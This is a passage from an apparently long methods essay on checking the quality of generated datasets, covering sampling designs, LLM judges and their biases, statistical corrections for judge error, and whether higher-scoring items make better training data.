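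Stratified sampling avoids this by dividing the dataset into groups, called strata, and drawing a random sample from each. Label, topic and prompt are sensible ways to divide generated data. Dividing by prompt helps because a bad prompt spoils only its own items. But each stratum needs enough sampled items to support its own conclusion. If a team splits 50 items among four emotions and finds no errors in the 12 labelled "sadness", up to 22% of the dataset's "sadness" labels could still be wrong.

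If each stratum's share of the sample matches its share of the dataset, as in *Governance by Evidence* (2025), the ordinary average is a fair estimate. Otherwise the team has to weight the results, and this matters most when it deliberately reads suspicious items. Suppose an automatic filter flags 500 of 10,000 items, and annotators read 100 flagged and 100 unflagged ones:

| Items | In the dataset | Read | Wrong | Each item read stands for | Estimated wrong items |
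|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 100 | 40 | 5 | 200 |
| Unflagged | 9,500 | 100 | 2 | 95 | 190 |

Without weights, the error rate would appear to be 42 out of 200, or 21%. The weighted estimate is 390 out of 10,000, or 3.9%. One more error among the sampled unflagged items would raise the weighted estimate by almost a percentage point.

*Tampered ML* (2026), a test of whether language models can judge machine-learning research, uses such weights. Items that models had found difficult were overrepresented in the sample that human reviewers saw. After reweighting, the estimated share of valid items was between 81% and 91%.

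A simpler approach is to keep the suspicious items out of the estimate. In *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026), auditors checked 293 random records and all 35 records with labels the model had marked as low-confidence. They removed 31 of the 38 low-confidence labels, so checking them was an efficient way to find errors. But the published precision of the model's labels, 95.9%, comes only from the random records.

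A team can also adjust the sample as results come in. The method in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) uses the results so far to predict the error rate in each stratum, then draws more often from strata that are large and uncertain. Every unchecked item keeps some chance of selection, and the method weights each result by the inverse of that chance. On 33,403 wildlife labels from Kenya, it typically took 603 expert checks to estimate the error rate to within two percentage points, compared with 4,021 for an older method. Part of this reduction comes from a better way of calculating the interval, but choosing items this way also beat random selection on all four datasets tested.

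Their intervals remain valid whenever the auditor stops. With an ordinary 95% interval, a team that recalculates after every few items and stops as soon as it likes the result will be wrong more than 5% of the time.

### Accepting or rejecting a batch

A team that only needs to know whether a batch is good enough to use can apply acceptance sampling, which Klie and colleagues borrow from manufacturing, instead of estimating the error rate. The team reads a sample and rejects the whole batch if the sample contains more than a set number of errors.

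*Towards Generalizable Visually Grounded Exploration of Household Devices* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule of this kind to check annotations for a benchmark of simulated appliances. Human annotators marked buttons and knobs in pictures and recorded how each one worked. Reviewers checked a random 10% of every batch, which meant at least 100 pictures or 200 of these records. They accepted an annotator's work only if the error rate was below 5%, and otherwise rejected and reassigned it. The same rule would work for a batch of generated text.

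How well the rule separates good batches from bad ones depends on the number of items checked. For a batch of 1,000 with 100 checked, a rate below 5% means at most four errors:

| True error rate | Chance that the batch passes |
|---|---|
| 2% | 96% |
| 3% | 83% |
| 5% | 43% |
| 8% | 8% |

The rule reliably stops very bad batches, but a batch exactly at the limit still passes 43% of the time. Resampling after a rejection raises that to about 81% if the team allows three fresh samples in total. After a rejection, the team should fix the prompt or the items before it samples again.

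Klie and colleagues design the rule more carefully. The team first chooses an error rate it would accept and a higher one it would want to reject. It then sets limits on the risk of rejecting a good batch and the risk of accepting a bad one. A program finds the smallest sample, and the most errors allowed in it, that keep both risks within those limits.

Checking items one at a time and stopping once the result is clear can save even more work. On a set of film reviews with 2% wrong labels, a fixed sample required 305 checks under the less strict of two standards, while checking one at a time took 155 on average. The saving is smaller when the true error rate lies between the two chosen rates, because the result takes longer to become clear.

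### The cost of reading everything

Reading every item would remove sampling error. At 100 seconds per item, about the pace of the annotators in *MiniCheck*, having three annotators read each of 100,000 items would take about 8,300 hours in total. That is more than four years of full-time work for one person, and at $15 an hour it would cost about $125,000. A sample of 300 would take the same three people 25 hours in total.

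A full check is realistic for smaller datasets. Checking all 4,678 items in Emotion would take about 390 hours, which may be worthwhile for a test set that many researchers will use. When the items are harder to judge, even a modest collection can take too long to check in full. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) estimates that labelling every line of its software collection would take well over 5,000 hours, so its annotators labelled a stratified sample of 381 files instead. A team can also have a language model score the items that people don't read, provided the team checks the model's scores against human ones.

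### Faults that no single item shows

Scoring items one at a time misses some faults, however many items people score, because those faults lie in how items relate to each other. Suppose a dataset of 100,000 items consists of 50,000 texts and a near-copy of each. A random sample of 300 has only about a 36% chance of including at least one text together with its near-copy. Even if it does, an annotator who scores each text on its own merits will not mark either one down for the duplication.

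Four such faults are common, and each needs a measurement over the whole dataset:

| Fault | Why every item can still pass | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicates | Each copy is fluent, true and correctly labelled. | The share of items whose closest match exceeds a set similarity |
| Narrow topics | A good text about football is still good if most of the others are about football. | The effective number of topics, compared with real data |
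| Skewed classes | Every "joy" label can be right even if "sadness" hardly occurs. | The share of items with each label, compared with the intended share |
| Cues that give the label away | A natural sentence can contain a phrase that the generator uses for only one label. | The accuracy of a classifier that sees only the cue, compared with guessing |

The effective number of topics is e raised to the power H, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ and pᵢ is the share of items on topic i. Ten equally common topics count as ten. If one of the ten takes up 91% of the items and the others 1% each, the effective number is about 1.6. Ecologists use the same formula for species, and wrong labels can distort the result. For the Kenyan data, Lin and colleagues report a diversity of 8.16 with the submitted labels but 4.94 after experts corrected them. A team that relies on automatic topic labels could overestimate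 variety in the same way.

Larson and Leach found three of the four faults in RVL-CDIP, whose categories are balanced. About 35% of the test documents had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training data, so a model could score well on them by memory. The documents all come from one industry, and models that used only page images were 14 to 28 percentage points less accurate on documents from elsewhere. Most pages also carry an identification code from the lawsuits. A classifier given only features of these codes chose the right category 69% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing, and a leading model's accuracy fell 11 points when the researchers removed the codes.

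These percentages come from scanned documents, so they can't be applied to generated text. But a language model that writes thousands of items from a few prompts could easily repeat itself, and use the same phrase whenever it is prompted to express anger.

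## Using language models to apply the rubric at scale

A language model that applies a rubric in place of a person, called an LLM judge, can score items that no person has time to read, and it costs very little. In *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wang, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generated test problems about networks, such as finding the shortest route between two points, and had a model score the problems' quality. The 265 calls cost 13 cents in total.

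### The usual arrangement

A team that checks its judge usually proceeds like this:

1. People score a random sample of items with the rubric.
2. The judge scores the same sample with the same rubric.
3. The team measures how well the two sets of scores agree.
4. If the agreement is high enough, the judge scores the whole dataset.

The human scores may be wrong. If annotators overlook false statements, a model judge that catches them will agree less with the human scores, and so seem less accurate, than one that misses them too.

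A judge that is related to the generator, or is the same model, may prefer the generator's style or repeat its mistakes. A model that has learned the false claim that Marie Curie died in Paris could write it in a tribute and then mark it as accurate. *Metric Match* (2026) lists self-preference among the known failures of LLM judges, but its effect on scores for generated training data is unclear. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early case for LLM judges, found that most of them favoured whichever answer came first, but had too little data to determine whether they favoured their own. Wang and colleagues calculate the cost of both generating and judging at DeepSeek-V3.2's prices, which suggests that it did both.

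A team can test a judge for self-preference by having both people and the judge score texts from several generators, including one related to the judge. If the judge's acceptance rate is six percentage points higher than people's for the related model's texts, but only one point higher for the other models' texts, self-preference probably explains the difference.

Agreement can also look too high when the team has tuned the rubric or the judge's prompt on the validation sample. Suppose a team tries 20 wordings on 50 items, and with each wording the judge would agree with people on 80% of all items. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated from one wording to the next, the best wording will show about 90% agreement on the sample by luck. Some mistakes will usually be shared across wordings, which makes the effect smaller. Teams can avoid the problem by tuning on one set of human-scored items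 and measuring agreement on another.

The last step fails if the full dataset differs from the sample. For example, a team may check its judge on a pilot batch and then change the generator's prompt or add a language. The agreement it measured may not hold for the new texts.

### How often researchers check their judges

Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, collected 14,171 papers from four language-technology conferences between 2020 and 2025 and analysed the 3,334 that covered the 30 most common text-generation tasks. Fewer than 1% of the papers used LLM judges before 2023, but 46% did in 2025. The share that used human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%.

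Only 16% of all the 2025 papers, and roughly a third of those that used a language model as a judge, compared the judge's scores with people's. Many others could easily have done so. Of the 179 papers that used both a judge and people but didn't compare them, 76% had both score at least one of the same criteria.

In papers that compared language models' scores with people's, the two correlated moderately highly for overall quality. For fluency and coherence, the median correlation was near or below 0.4, and the results varied widely.

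Language models extracted most of this information. Three answered questions about each paper, and a fourth checked the answers. When people read 110 of the papers, they agreed with the final answer about judges in 95% of cases and about human evaluation in 90%. The gap between 46% and 43% is small compared with these rates of disagreement, so it is safer to conclude that the two methods are now about equally common.

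The correlations come from only 70 papers, which people read manually because the conversion from PDF had lost most of the tables. Correlation, like kappa, can also be low because nearly every item gets the same score, even if the judge is good. Since most generated English is now fluent, this may explain some of the low correlations for fluency.

### Judges that confuse criteria

A judge can also fail by scoring something other than the criterion in its prompt. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score summaries from SummEval, a dataset that experts had already scored for fluency, coherence, relevance and consistency with the source. GPT-3.5's scores for one criterion sometimes correlated more strongly with the experts' scores for a different one. Its scores for the four criteria were also much more alike than the experts'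 were. The researchers found that its explanations for one criterion drew on others, similar to the halo effect in people.

They then designed 18 ways to damage a text, each meant to affect one quality but not unrelated ones. Changing "Josh wants to buy a tablet" to "Josh want to buying a tablet" should lower the score for grammar but not for factual agreement with the source. Reversing the order of the sentences should lower only coherence. Human annotators checked which criteria each change ought to affect. The tests confirmed that language models, even GPT-4, confuse the criteria with one another.

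Both models are long out of date, so the result doesn't show how badly current judges confuse criteria. But a team can still use the method by damaging a few dozen of its own items in this way and seeing which of the judge's scores fall.

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 biases, including a preference for longer answers, and found that bias was still common even in strong models.

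### Close agreement on small samples

Some recent papers on generated datasets report much better agreement. In *LUNAR*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) generated app histories for 150 imaginary users, along with questions they might ask an assistant. Two annotators and a judge scored a sample of each from 1 to 5. Wang and colleagues had two annotators score 20 of their network problems on the same scale, without seeing each other's scores or the judge's.

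| Material | Items | Judge and people | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUNAR histories | 30 | 94.5% exact agreement | 94.4% |
| LUNAR questions | 100 | 81.5% exact agreement | 85.4% |
| Network problems | 20 | Weighted kappa 0.887 and 0.880 | 0.903 |

Nearly all the LUNAR scores are at the top of the scale. For the questions, the two annotators' averages were both 4.99 for realism, and 4.79 and 4.73 for how human the wording seemed. An average of 4.79 means at most 21% of the ratings were below 5. Across both criteria, a judge that gave every question a 5 would therefore have matched the annotators at least 87% of the time, more often than the real judge did.

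The judge did slightly better on the histories. Always giving one of the seven qualities a 4 and the other six a 5 would have produced about 91% agreement if nearly all the human scores for the first quality were 4s and 5s. Zhang and colleagues also compared a judge with people on 40 answers from the assistants they were testing, which varied much more in quality. Agreement was 76.6% on personalisation and 71.1% on privacy, but these figures aren't directly comparable because they measure agreement on rankings.

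The kappas for the network problems can't come from uniform scores, which would make kappa low or undefined. But in a sample of 20, one item can make kappa high or low. Suppose a person gives 19 problems a 5 and one nonsensical problem a 1. The judge also gives the nonsensical problem a 1, but gives two of the others a 4 and the rest a 5. Weighted kappa is 0.94 with the nonsensical problem included and 0 without it.

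Pooling the four criteria also hides differences between them, as it did for Zhao and colleagues' rewritten tweets. For naturalness alone, the judge's kappas with the two annotators were 0.598 and 0.701. The annotators' agreement with each other was only 0.576, so the criterion was probably hard to apply. Because Wang and colleagues delete problems that score below 3 on any criterion, the most useful figure would be the share of such problems that the judge catches, but a sample of 20 is too small to estimate it.

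A different problem arises when the judge has already filtered the data. In *BASIS*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated conversations in which a user asks for help based on a mistaken belief. Whenever a judge scored an item below 4 out of 5, the system revised it, and after five failed attempts discarded it. The 390 surviving items averaged 4.41 from the judge and 4.34 from people. These averages are close, but we can't tell from them whether people and the judge rated the same items highly.

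The judge also gave higher scores than people did in 18 of the 20 combinations of topic and criterion. Some of this gap is expected, because items that the judge overrates are more likely to pass the filter. For conversation realism, the judge's averages were just above the threshold of 4 in all four topics, while the human averages were just below it. A team should therefore have people score the data after the last filter rather than rely on the filter's scores.

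Agreement can be much lower when the choices are difficult. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2's choice matched a person's in only 68% of 39,716 comparisons between two models' answers. People often disagree about such comparisons too, so even a perfect judge wouldn't reach 100%.

### Correcting the judge's average

A judge that makes mistakes can still help to estimate the quality of a dataset if the team measures its average error and corrects for it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a general method for this. For an average score, it comes down to:

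estimate = judge's mean on all items + mean of (human score − judge's score) on the checked items

Suppose a judge accepts 93% of 10,000 items. People check a random 200 of them and accept 86%, while the judge accepts 92% of the same 200. The human rate is 6 percentage points lower than the judge's on this sample, so the estimated human acceptance rate for all 10,000 items is 93% minus 6 points, or 87%.

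The estimate is one point higher than the 86% from people alone. The judge accepted slightly more of the whole dataset than of the sample, which suggests the sample was slightly worse than the rest.

With n checked items and N items in total, the 95% confidence interval is:

estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of the differences / n + variance of the judge's scores / N)

The second term is tiny when N is large, so the width depends mainly on how often the judge and people disagree about individual items. These are three possibilities for the 200 checked items, all with the same acceptance rates:

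| Only the judge accepts | Only people accept | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 87% ± 3.3 points |
| 16 | 4 | 87% ± 4.3 points |
| 26 | 14 | 87% ± 6.2 points |

Without the judge, the textbook formula gives 86% ± 4.8 points. The judge therefore makes the estimate more precise only if it disagrees with people on fewer than about 25 of the 200 items. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) avoids this problem by weighting the judge's scores by how informative they are. If they are useless, the weight falls to zero, so the estimate is essentially never less precise than one based on human scores alone.

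The correction removes the judge's average bias, whatever the cause. If the judge accepts too many items because a related model wrote them, the checked items will reveal this too. But the method has several limits:

- It doesn't identify the bad items. In the example, about 1,300 of the 10,000 items are bad, but the judge rejects only 700. Deleting those would leave at least 600 bad items in the dataset.
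- It treats the human scores as correct. If people miss a false statement, the estimate will count it as true.
- The checked items have to be a random sample of the same dataset. If people check only easy items, they may underestimate the judge's error.
- The team can't use the same items to tune the rubric and to correct the judge. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, call this double-dipping. In their example with house prices, it made the confidence intervals too narrow.

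*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) instead applies the correction described earlier for human annotators, which uses the rates at which the judge accepts correct and wrong items. One generator's mistakes may be easier for the judge to detect than another's, so rates measured on one dataset may not hold for a new one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore recommends that researchers justify any correction they share between models. It also recommends reporting whether the judge's scores were corrected, how many human-scored items were used and what kinds of chance error the interval covers.

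### Deciding whether a judge may replace a person

A team may want to know whether it can use a judge instead of hiring another annotator. People disagree with one another, so expecting the judge to match them perfectly would be unfair. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask whether the judge agrees with a group of annotators as well as one of its own members does. The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items:

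1. Set one annotator aside.
2. For each item, compare how closely the judge and that annotator match the remaining annotators.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the annotator, and the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
4. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus an allowance, which reflects the lower cost of the judge. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
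5. Repeat this for every annotator, and correct for the number of tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose the judge matches the other annotators better than the first annotator does on 10 of 100 items, worse on 12, and equally well on 78. Counting ties for both, the judge's share is 88% and the annotator's is 90%. With an allowance of 0.2, the judge clearly wins. With 0.1, it would lose if the other two comparisons came out the same way. The team should therefore choose the allowance before it sees the results.

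Calderon and colleagues tested six models, all now outdated, on ten datasets. On nine, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. On SummEval, most models passed for coherence and relevance but failed for fluency and consistency. A judge can correlate weakly with people and still match them as well as they match each other, so the coherence result is compatible with the low correlations that Yang and colleagues found.

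The prompt also mattered. No model passed on SummEval as a whole without examples, but two did when the prompt included four scored examples. In the earlier experiment by Hu and colleagues on the same dataset, adding examples lowered GPT-3.5's average correlation with human scores. A team should therefore test the exact combination of model and prompt it plans to use.

The basic test has a serious weakness when nearly every item is good. If most annotators accept every item, a judge that accepts everything always agrees with the majority, so it passes regardless of what the items contain. Calderon and colleagues suggest a modified version for such unbalanced data. Planting errors in the items would also reveal this problem, because the judge would accept them.

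*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that doesn't require the same people to score every item. It repeatedly draws a random set of items with at least three human scores each, replaces one score per item with the judge's, and measures how agreement changes. The judge passes if the replacement increases disagreement by no more than 10%, with allowance for chance. The test measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, so matches expected by chance don't help the judge. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only if the human scores have an alpha of at least 0.2.

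They applied the test to 18 judges and 20 datasets. With the standard prompt, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 35%. With the best of five prompting methods for each combination, this rose to 95, or 47%, though choosing the best of several results makes passing easier. Whether a judge passed depended mainly on the task, so a judge that passes for label accuracy still needs a separate test for coherence.

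## Whether higher scores mean better training data

Once a judge can score every item, a team can train on only the highest-scoring ones. This assumes that higher-scoring items make better training data. To test the assumption, researchers can select several sets from the same pool in different ways, train the same model on each and compare the results. The sets should be the same size, because otherwise the amount of data could explain any difference in results.

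### AlpaGasus and a simpler rival

Alpaca, an early open instruction dataset, contains 52,002 items with answers from an OpenAI model. Its makers borrowed the Self-Instruct method. Output in the original Self-Instruct dataset passed all three checks only 54% of the time, so there was good reason to filter Alpaca. In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT score the accuracy of each answer from 0 to 5 and kept the 9,229 items that scored at least 4.5. They trained LLaMA models on this selection, on a random selection of the same size and on the full dataset.

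GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the model trained on the high-scoring items to both of the others. Three people also compared its answers with those of the full-data model on 160 prompts. By majority vote, it won 63 comparisons, tied 64 and lost 33, a gap that chance would rarely produce. But nobody compared it by hand with the model trained on random items, which is the fairer test of the scores. For that comparison, the evidence comes from GPT-4 and from standard benchmarks. These are the results for the smaller LLaMA model:

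| Benchmark | Random 9,229 items | Top-scored 9,229 items | All 52,002 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning) | 31.89 | 33.76 | 33.01 |
| DROP (reading) | 25.88 | 26.03 | 25.87 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 11.59 | 12.20 | 11.69 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 36.93 | 38.78 | 40.86 |

Training on the top-scored items gave better results than training on random ones on all four benchmarks, but two of the differences are tiny. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the scores of 12.20% and 11.59% differ by one problem. On MMLU, training on the full dataset gave a better result than training on either selection.

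Selecting items by length, a much cruder method, later worked better than selecting them by score. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, trained a model on the 1,000 Alpaca items with the longest answers. In comparisons judged by GPT-4 and PaLM-2, it did better than a model trained on the 1,000 items with the highest ChatGPT scores. Most of the long answers had scored only 3.5, so the AlpaGasus filter would have removed them.

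The model trained on long answers also wrote longer ones than its rival, so the judges' preference for length may explain part of its lead, but probably not all of it. It also beat a model trained on LIMA, a set of 1,000 items that people had carefully selected or written, even though the two models' answers were about equally long. In a separate test, people told to ignore length preferred the long-answer model to the full-data model in 71% of 425 comparisons.

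Long answers may contain more to learn. *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) used a tool that separates a model's internal activity into distinct features, and found a correlation of 0.92 between the length of Alpaca texts and the richness of their features. But longer texts will almost inevitably activate more features, so the correlation doesn't show that the features caused the improvement. Selecting items by ChatGPT's scores was better than random selection at finding useful ones, but selecting by length was better still.

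The evidence is also mixed when researchers score whole datasets. *CYCLE-INSTRUCT* (2025) used GPT-4o mini to rate how well questions and answers matched in 500 items from each of several generation methods. The average ratings correlated strongly with the performance of models trained on each method's data. But a method that produces better-matched pairs may also produce more varied ones, so the better matching may not have caused the better performance. In *SynQuE* (2025), scores from four small models had rank correlations of only 0.10 to 0.28 with the measure of dataset quality they were meant to predict. Adding a prompt against hallucination raised one of these correlations from 0.28 to 0.53 and lowered another from 0.25 to 0.15.

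### Five selections from the same pool

Ha Xuan and colleagues tested the assumption with their generated news and sentiment items in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba. Two tasks in four languages make eight combinations. For each one, Qwen2.5-14B generated up to 192 candidates, and five methods each selected 64 of them:

- **First 64** keeps the candidates that the generator returned first.
- **Quality** keeps those with the highest quality ratings, as in AlpaGasus.
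- **Quality and variety** combines the ratings with measures of complexity and diversity.
- **Filter, then random** discards candidates that fail the automatic checks and chooses among the rest at random.
- **Filter, then rank** applies the same checks and ranks the rest by a combined score.

The researchers added the same 64 real examples to each selection and trained a small classifier on the resulting 128 items. They measured its performance with Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each category, which counts rare categories as much as common ones. A larger Qwen2.5 model judged the labels and the quality of the texts.

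| Selection | Labels judged correct | Judged quality | Macro-F1, all eight combinations | Macro-F1, five informative combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, then rank | 0.904 | 0.746 | 0.163 | 0.163 |
| Quality | 0.890 | 0.749 | 0.202 | 0.226 |
| Quality and variety | 0.869 | 0.737 | 0.128 | 0.103 |
| Filter, then random | 0.836 | 0.718 | 0.133 | 0.114 |
| First 64 | 0.767 | 0.662 | 0.167 | 0.156 |

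Training on the selection whose labels the judge rated most accurate produced a slightly worse classifier than training on the first 64 candidates. Ha Xuan and colleagues also ranked the five selections within each of the eight combinations, once by label correctness and once by Macro-F1. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.04, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. It was 0.90 for sentiment in Hausa but negative in four combinations.

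They conclude that a judge's view of the labels cannot replace a training test. This is sensible, but the experiment is too small to show that label correctness and training results are unrelated. A ranking of five selections can easily change by chance. Even averaged over eight combinations, a correlation of 0.04 is compatible with a true value from roughly −0.3 to 0.4.

The classifiers had also learned very little. With three equally common categories, a classifier that gives every text the same label has a Macro-F1 of 0.167, about the same as several averages in the table. In three combinations, nearly all the selections led to identical scores. Leaving out these combinations raises the correlation between the selections' average label correctness and average Macro-F1 from 0.10 to 0.50. The higher correlation suggests that Ha Xuan and colleagues' finding is weaker without the three combinations,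 although they argue that it is stronger because the "quality" selection's lead grows.

That lead comes entirely from news topics in Amharic and Hausa. In the other six combinations, "filter, then rank" was ahead three times and tied three times in the published scores. The researchers used only one random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training, so another run might have reversed the order. Their 95% intervals for the gain over the first 64 candidates run from −0.020 to 0.093 for "quality" and from −0.079 to 0.078 for "filter, then rank". Both intervals include zero, so neither method clearly helped.

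No speaker of the four languages checked the labels. The judge is from the same model family as the generator and may make the same mistakes, so the selection that scored 0.904 may not have had the best labels. The selection with the highest quality rating had the highest Macro-F1, although its rating was only 0.003 above the next.

Greater variety doesn't explain the result. The "quality" selection was the least varied of the five, and the most varied one did worst.

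### Human ratings and training results

No one seems to have published an experiment in which people score generated text with a rubric and researchers then train models on the high-scoring and low-scoring items. The scoring would be manageable, since one person could score 2,000 items in about 56 hours at 100 seconds each. A team could then train on the best 500, the worst 500 and a random 500, and repeat each run with several seeds.

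The closest study of text, *DataComp-LM* (2024), uses web pages. In it, 16 AI students and professors judged whether each of 499 pages would be useful for training a language model. Three people judged each page, and they agreed 71% of the time. Guessing would have produced at least 50% agreement.

The study then measured how often each automatic filter scored a document that people considered good above one they considered bad, and how well a model performed after training on the filter's selection. The filter closest to the human judgements ranked such pairs correctly about 82% of the time, but its model scored only 28.5% on a broad set of tasks. Among a group of simpler filters, the best and the worst both ranked about 73% of pairs correctly, and several of their models scored above 31%.

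*DataComp-LM* suggests that people may choose documents that are too similar to one another, but no model in the comparison trained on documents that people had chosen. The result shows that imitating human judgements doesn't guarantee a good filter, though human selection itself might still work. The annotators also judged overall usefulness, which is harder to predict than grammaticality or label accuracy.

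Generated data can improve models even when experts rate it below real data. In *Decoupling Patient Personas and Clinical Workflows* (2026), experts gave real doctor-patient conversations average scores of 9.67 to 10, depending on the criterion, and generated ones 7.51 to 8.49. Training on the generated conversations still improved most of the models. The study doesn't show whether higher-scoring conversations would have improved them more.

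In *Benchmarking the Alignment of Data-Quality Metrics, Human Judgment and Land-Cover Segmentation Performance*, Çağlar and Temizel (2026) studied images rather than text and had 88 people rate satellite images for realism. Training on the lowest-rated generated set alone gave an F1 of only 54.3%, but adding that set to the real images raised F1 from 76.5% to 77.6%.

### Usefulness depends on the learner and the other data

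An item's rubric score is the same whichever model trains on it, but the item may help one model and not another. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) had four language models write text without a prompt, then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on equal amounts of text from each.

The small model improved most when trained on text it had written itself, and second most on text from Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model in the same series. Text from Qwen3-8B, a more capable model, helped less, and text from Llama-3.2-1B often made the small model worse. A Llama model gained no more from Qwen's text than from its own, so Qwen's text was not better in general.

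The researchers also checked whether the learner already assigned high probability to the text that proved useful. At one setting, it assigned about equal probability to its own text and Llama's, but only its own text improved its reasoning. A perfect fluency score would presumably predict such a difference no better than these probabilities did. Still, the learners were tiny by current standards, some of the gains faded with further training, and the texts had no labels or instructions. The effect may be weaker for labelled data.

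An item's value also depends on the rest of the dataset. A near-copy of another item adds little, however well it scores, and dialogues that each seem realistic can together misrepresent how people talk. In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) took eight datasets for fact-checking and question answering and gradually replaced human items with ones written by GPT-3.5, keeping the total constant. Replacing up to 90% usually did little damage, but replacing the last 10% did a lot. Including just 125 human items in a dataset of 5,000 was reliably better than including none.

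Ashok and May also estimated how many generated items would match the benefit of 200 additional human ones. The estimate was about 17,000 for WANLI, a set of sentence pairs, but the median estimate for FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, was only 237. The larger estimates are rough because they extend a fitted curve far beyond the data. The generator, GPT-3.5, is also long out of date, although the general pattern held with GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. So in a dataset that is otherwise entirely generated, a slightly clumsy human item may be worth more than another generated item with full marks.

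### Human and generated data on the same budget

Human items are much more expensive than generated ones, so a team has to consider how many of each it could buy for the same money. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for preference data in *Human or Synthetic?*. They estimated that a human example costs $1.30, while a generated one costs about one cent for general helpfulness and two cents for summaries. For helpfulness, $100 buys 76 human examples or almost 10,000 generated ones.

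Researchers trained three open models and measured how often a judge preferred each model's answers to reference answers. At every budget up to $1,000, generated data did at least as well as human data. At $13,000, human data beat the best result from generated data for two of the three models on helpfulness, but for none on summaries. The benefit of generated data levelled off after a few hundred dollars. A single small model had written all of it, so further examples probably added little that was new.

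Language models both chose the preferred answers in the generated data and judged the trained models, which may have favoured generated data. However, the judge model's verdicts matched those of two of the researchers on 66% to 78% of a small sample. The researchers agreed with each other 60% of the time for summaries and 80% for helpfulness.

Spending the $13,000 on a mixture of the two kinds of data was, on average, no better than spending it all on the better kind. This result and Ashok and May's can both be right, though they seem to conflict, because the studies used different data and tasks. Ashok and May added a few human items to thousands of generated ones, while every mixture that Banerjee and colleagues tested contained at least 9,500 human examples. Banerjee and colleagues' tasks also did not have the definite answers that fact-checking has.

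### When wrong labels do the most harm

Label accuracy counts every wrong label equally, but some errors harm training more than others. Suppose 20% of angry tweets have the wrong label. If the errors are random, "anger" is still the most common label for every kind of angry tweet, and a classifier with enough examples can learn to use it. If the errors are all on sarcastic tweets, which the generator labels "joy", the classifier will learn to label them "joy" too. Label accuracy on angry tweets is 80% in both cases, but only random errors tend to cancel out as the dataset grows.

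Banerjee and colleagues measured the effect of what may be a systematic error in SHP, one of their human datasets. SHP infers people's preferences from Reddit scores, which jokes and early visibility also raise. Models trained on SHP did worse than the same models without any training, and restricting the topics or filtering by score did not solve the problem. Some of the harm may have come from the comments' style, since forum posts are unlike an assistant's answers.

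Generated data is probably prone to systematic errors too, because one model may write thousands of items from the same prompt. Annotators who reject a label should record the correct one so the team can see whether the same confusion recurs.

Random errors matter more in small datasets. Suppose a simple classifier learns whichever of two labels is more common among similar examples, and a random 20% of labels are wrong. It learns the wrong label 20% of the time from one example, about 6% of the time from five, and less than 0.1% of the time from 25. Real classifiers are more complicated and can memorise individual mistakes, but they also need enough correct examples to outweigh the wrong ones.

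A small dataset can make a model worse even without obvious label errors. When Banerjee and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B on human preferences between summaries, its win rate fell from 41% to 20% after 230 examples and took about 6,000 to return to its original level.

Rare categories are vulnerable to labelling errors even in large datasets. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 texts express sadness and all have the right label, but 1% of the other 9,900 are also labelled "sadness". That adds 99 wrong examples to the 100 right ones. Overall label accuracy is still 99%, but almost half of the classifier's "sadness" examples are wrong. A team should therefore report label accuracy for each category.

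### Reasons to score data anyway

Some faults are worth removing whether or not they affect benchmark scores. If 20 of 10,000 instruction items recommend a dangerous dose of a medicine, deleting them may not change the trained model's average score. But a model trained on them could repeat one of those doses to a user. The same applies to private information and hateful text.

A team may also need accurate data to keep its promises to others. Ha Xuan and colleagues recommend their "filter, then rank" method when a developer makes public claims about label correctness or must keep test data out of the training set, even though another selection had a higher Macro-F1. To support a public claim, though, people would need to confirm the judge's verdicts.

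Generated test items don't need to be useful as training data, but they still need clear questions and correct answer keys. In *DKL* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B used a scale of 1 to 10 to rate generated question-answer pairs about two books, and the researchers kept only the pairs that scored 10. This filter reduced one test set from 425 pairs to 313 and the other from 2,269 to 1,554. It removed about 71% of the pairs that people had identified as badly formed, so more than a quarter of those remained even with the strictest possible threshold.
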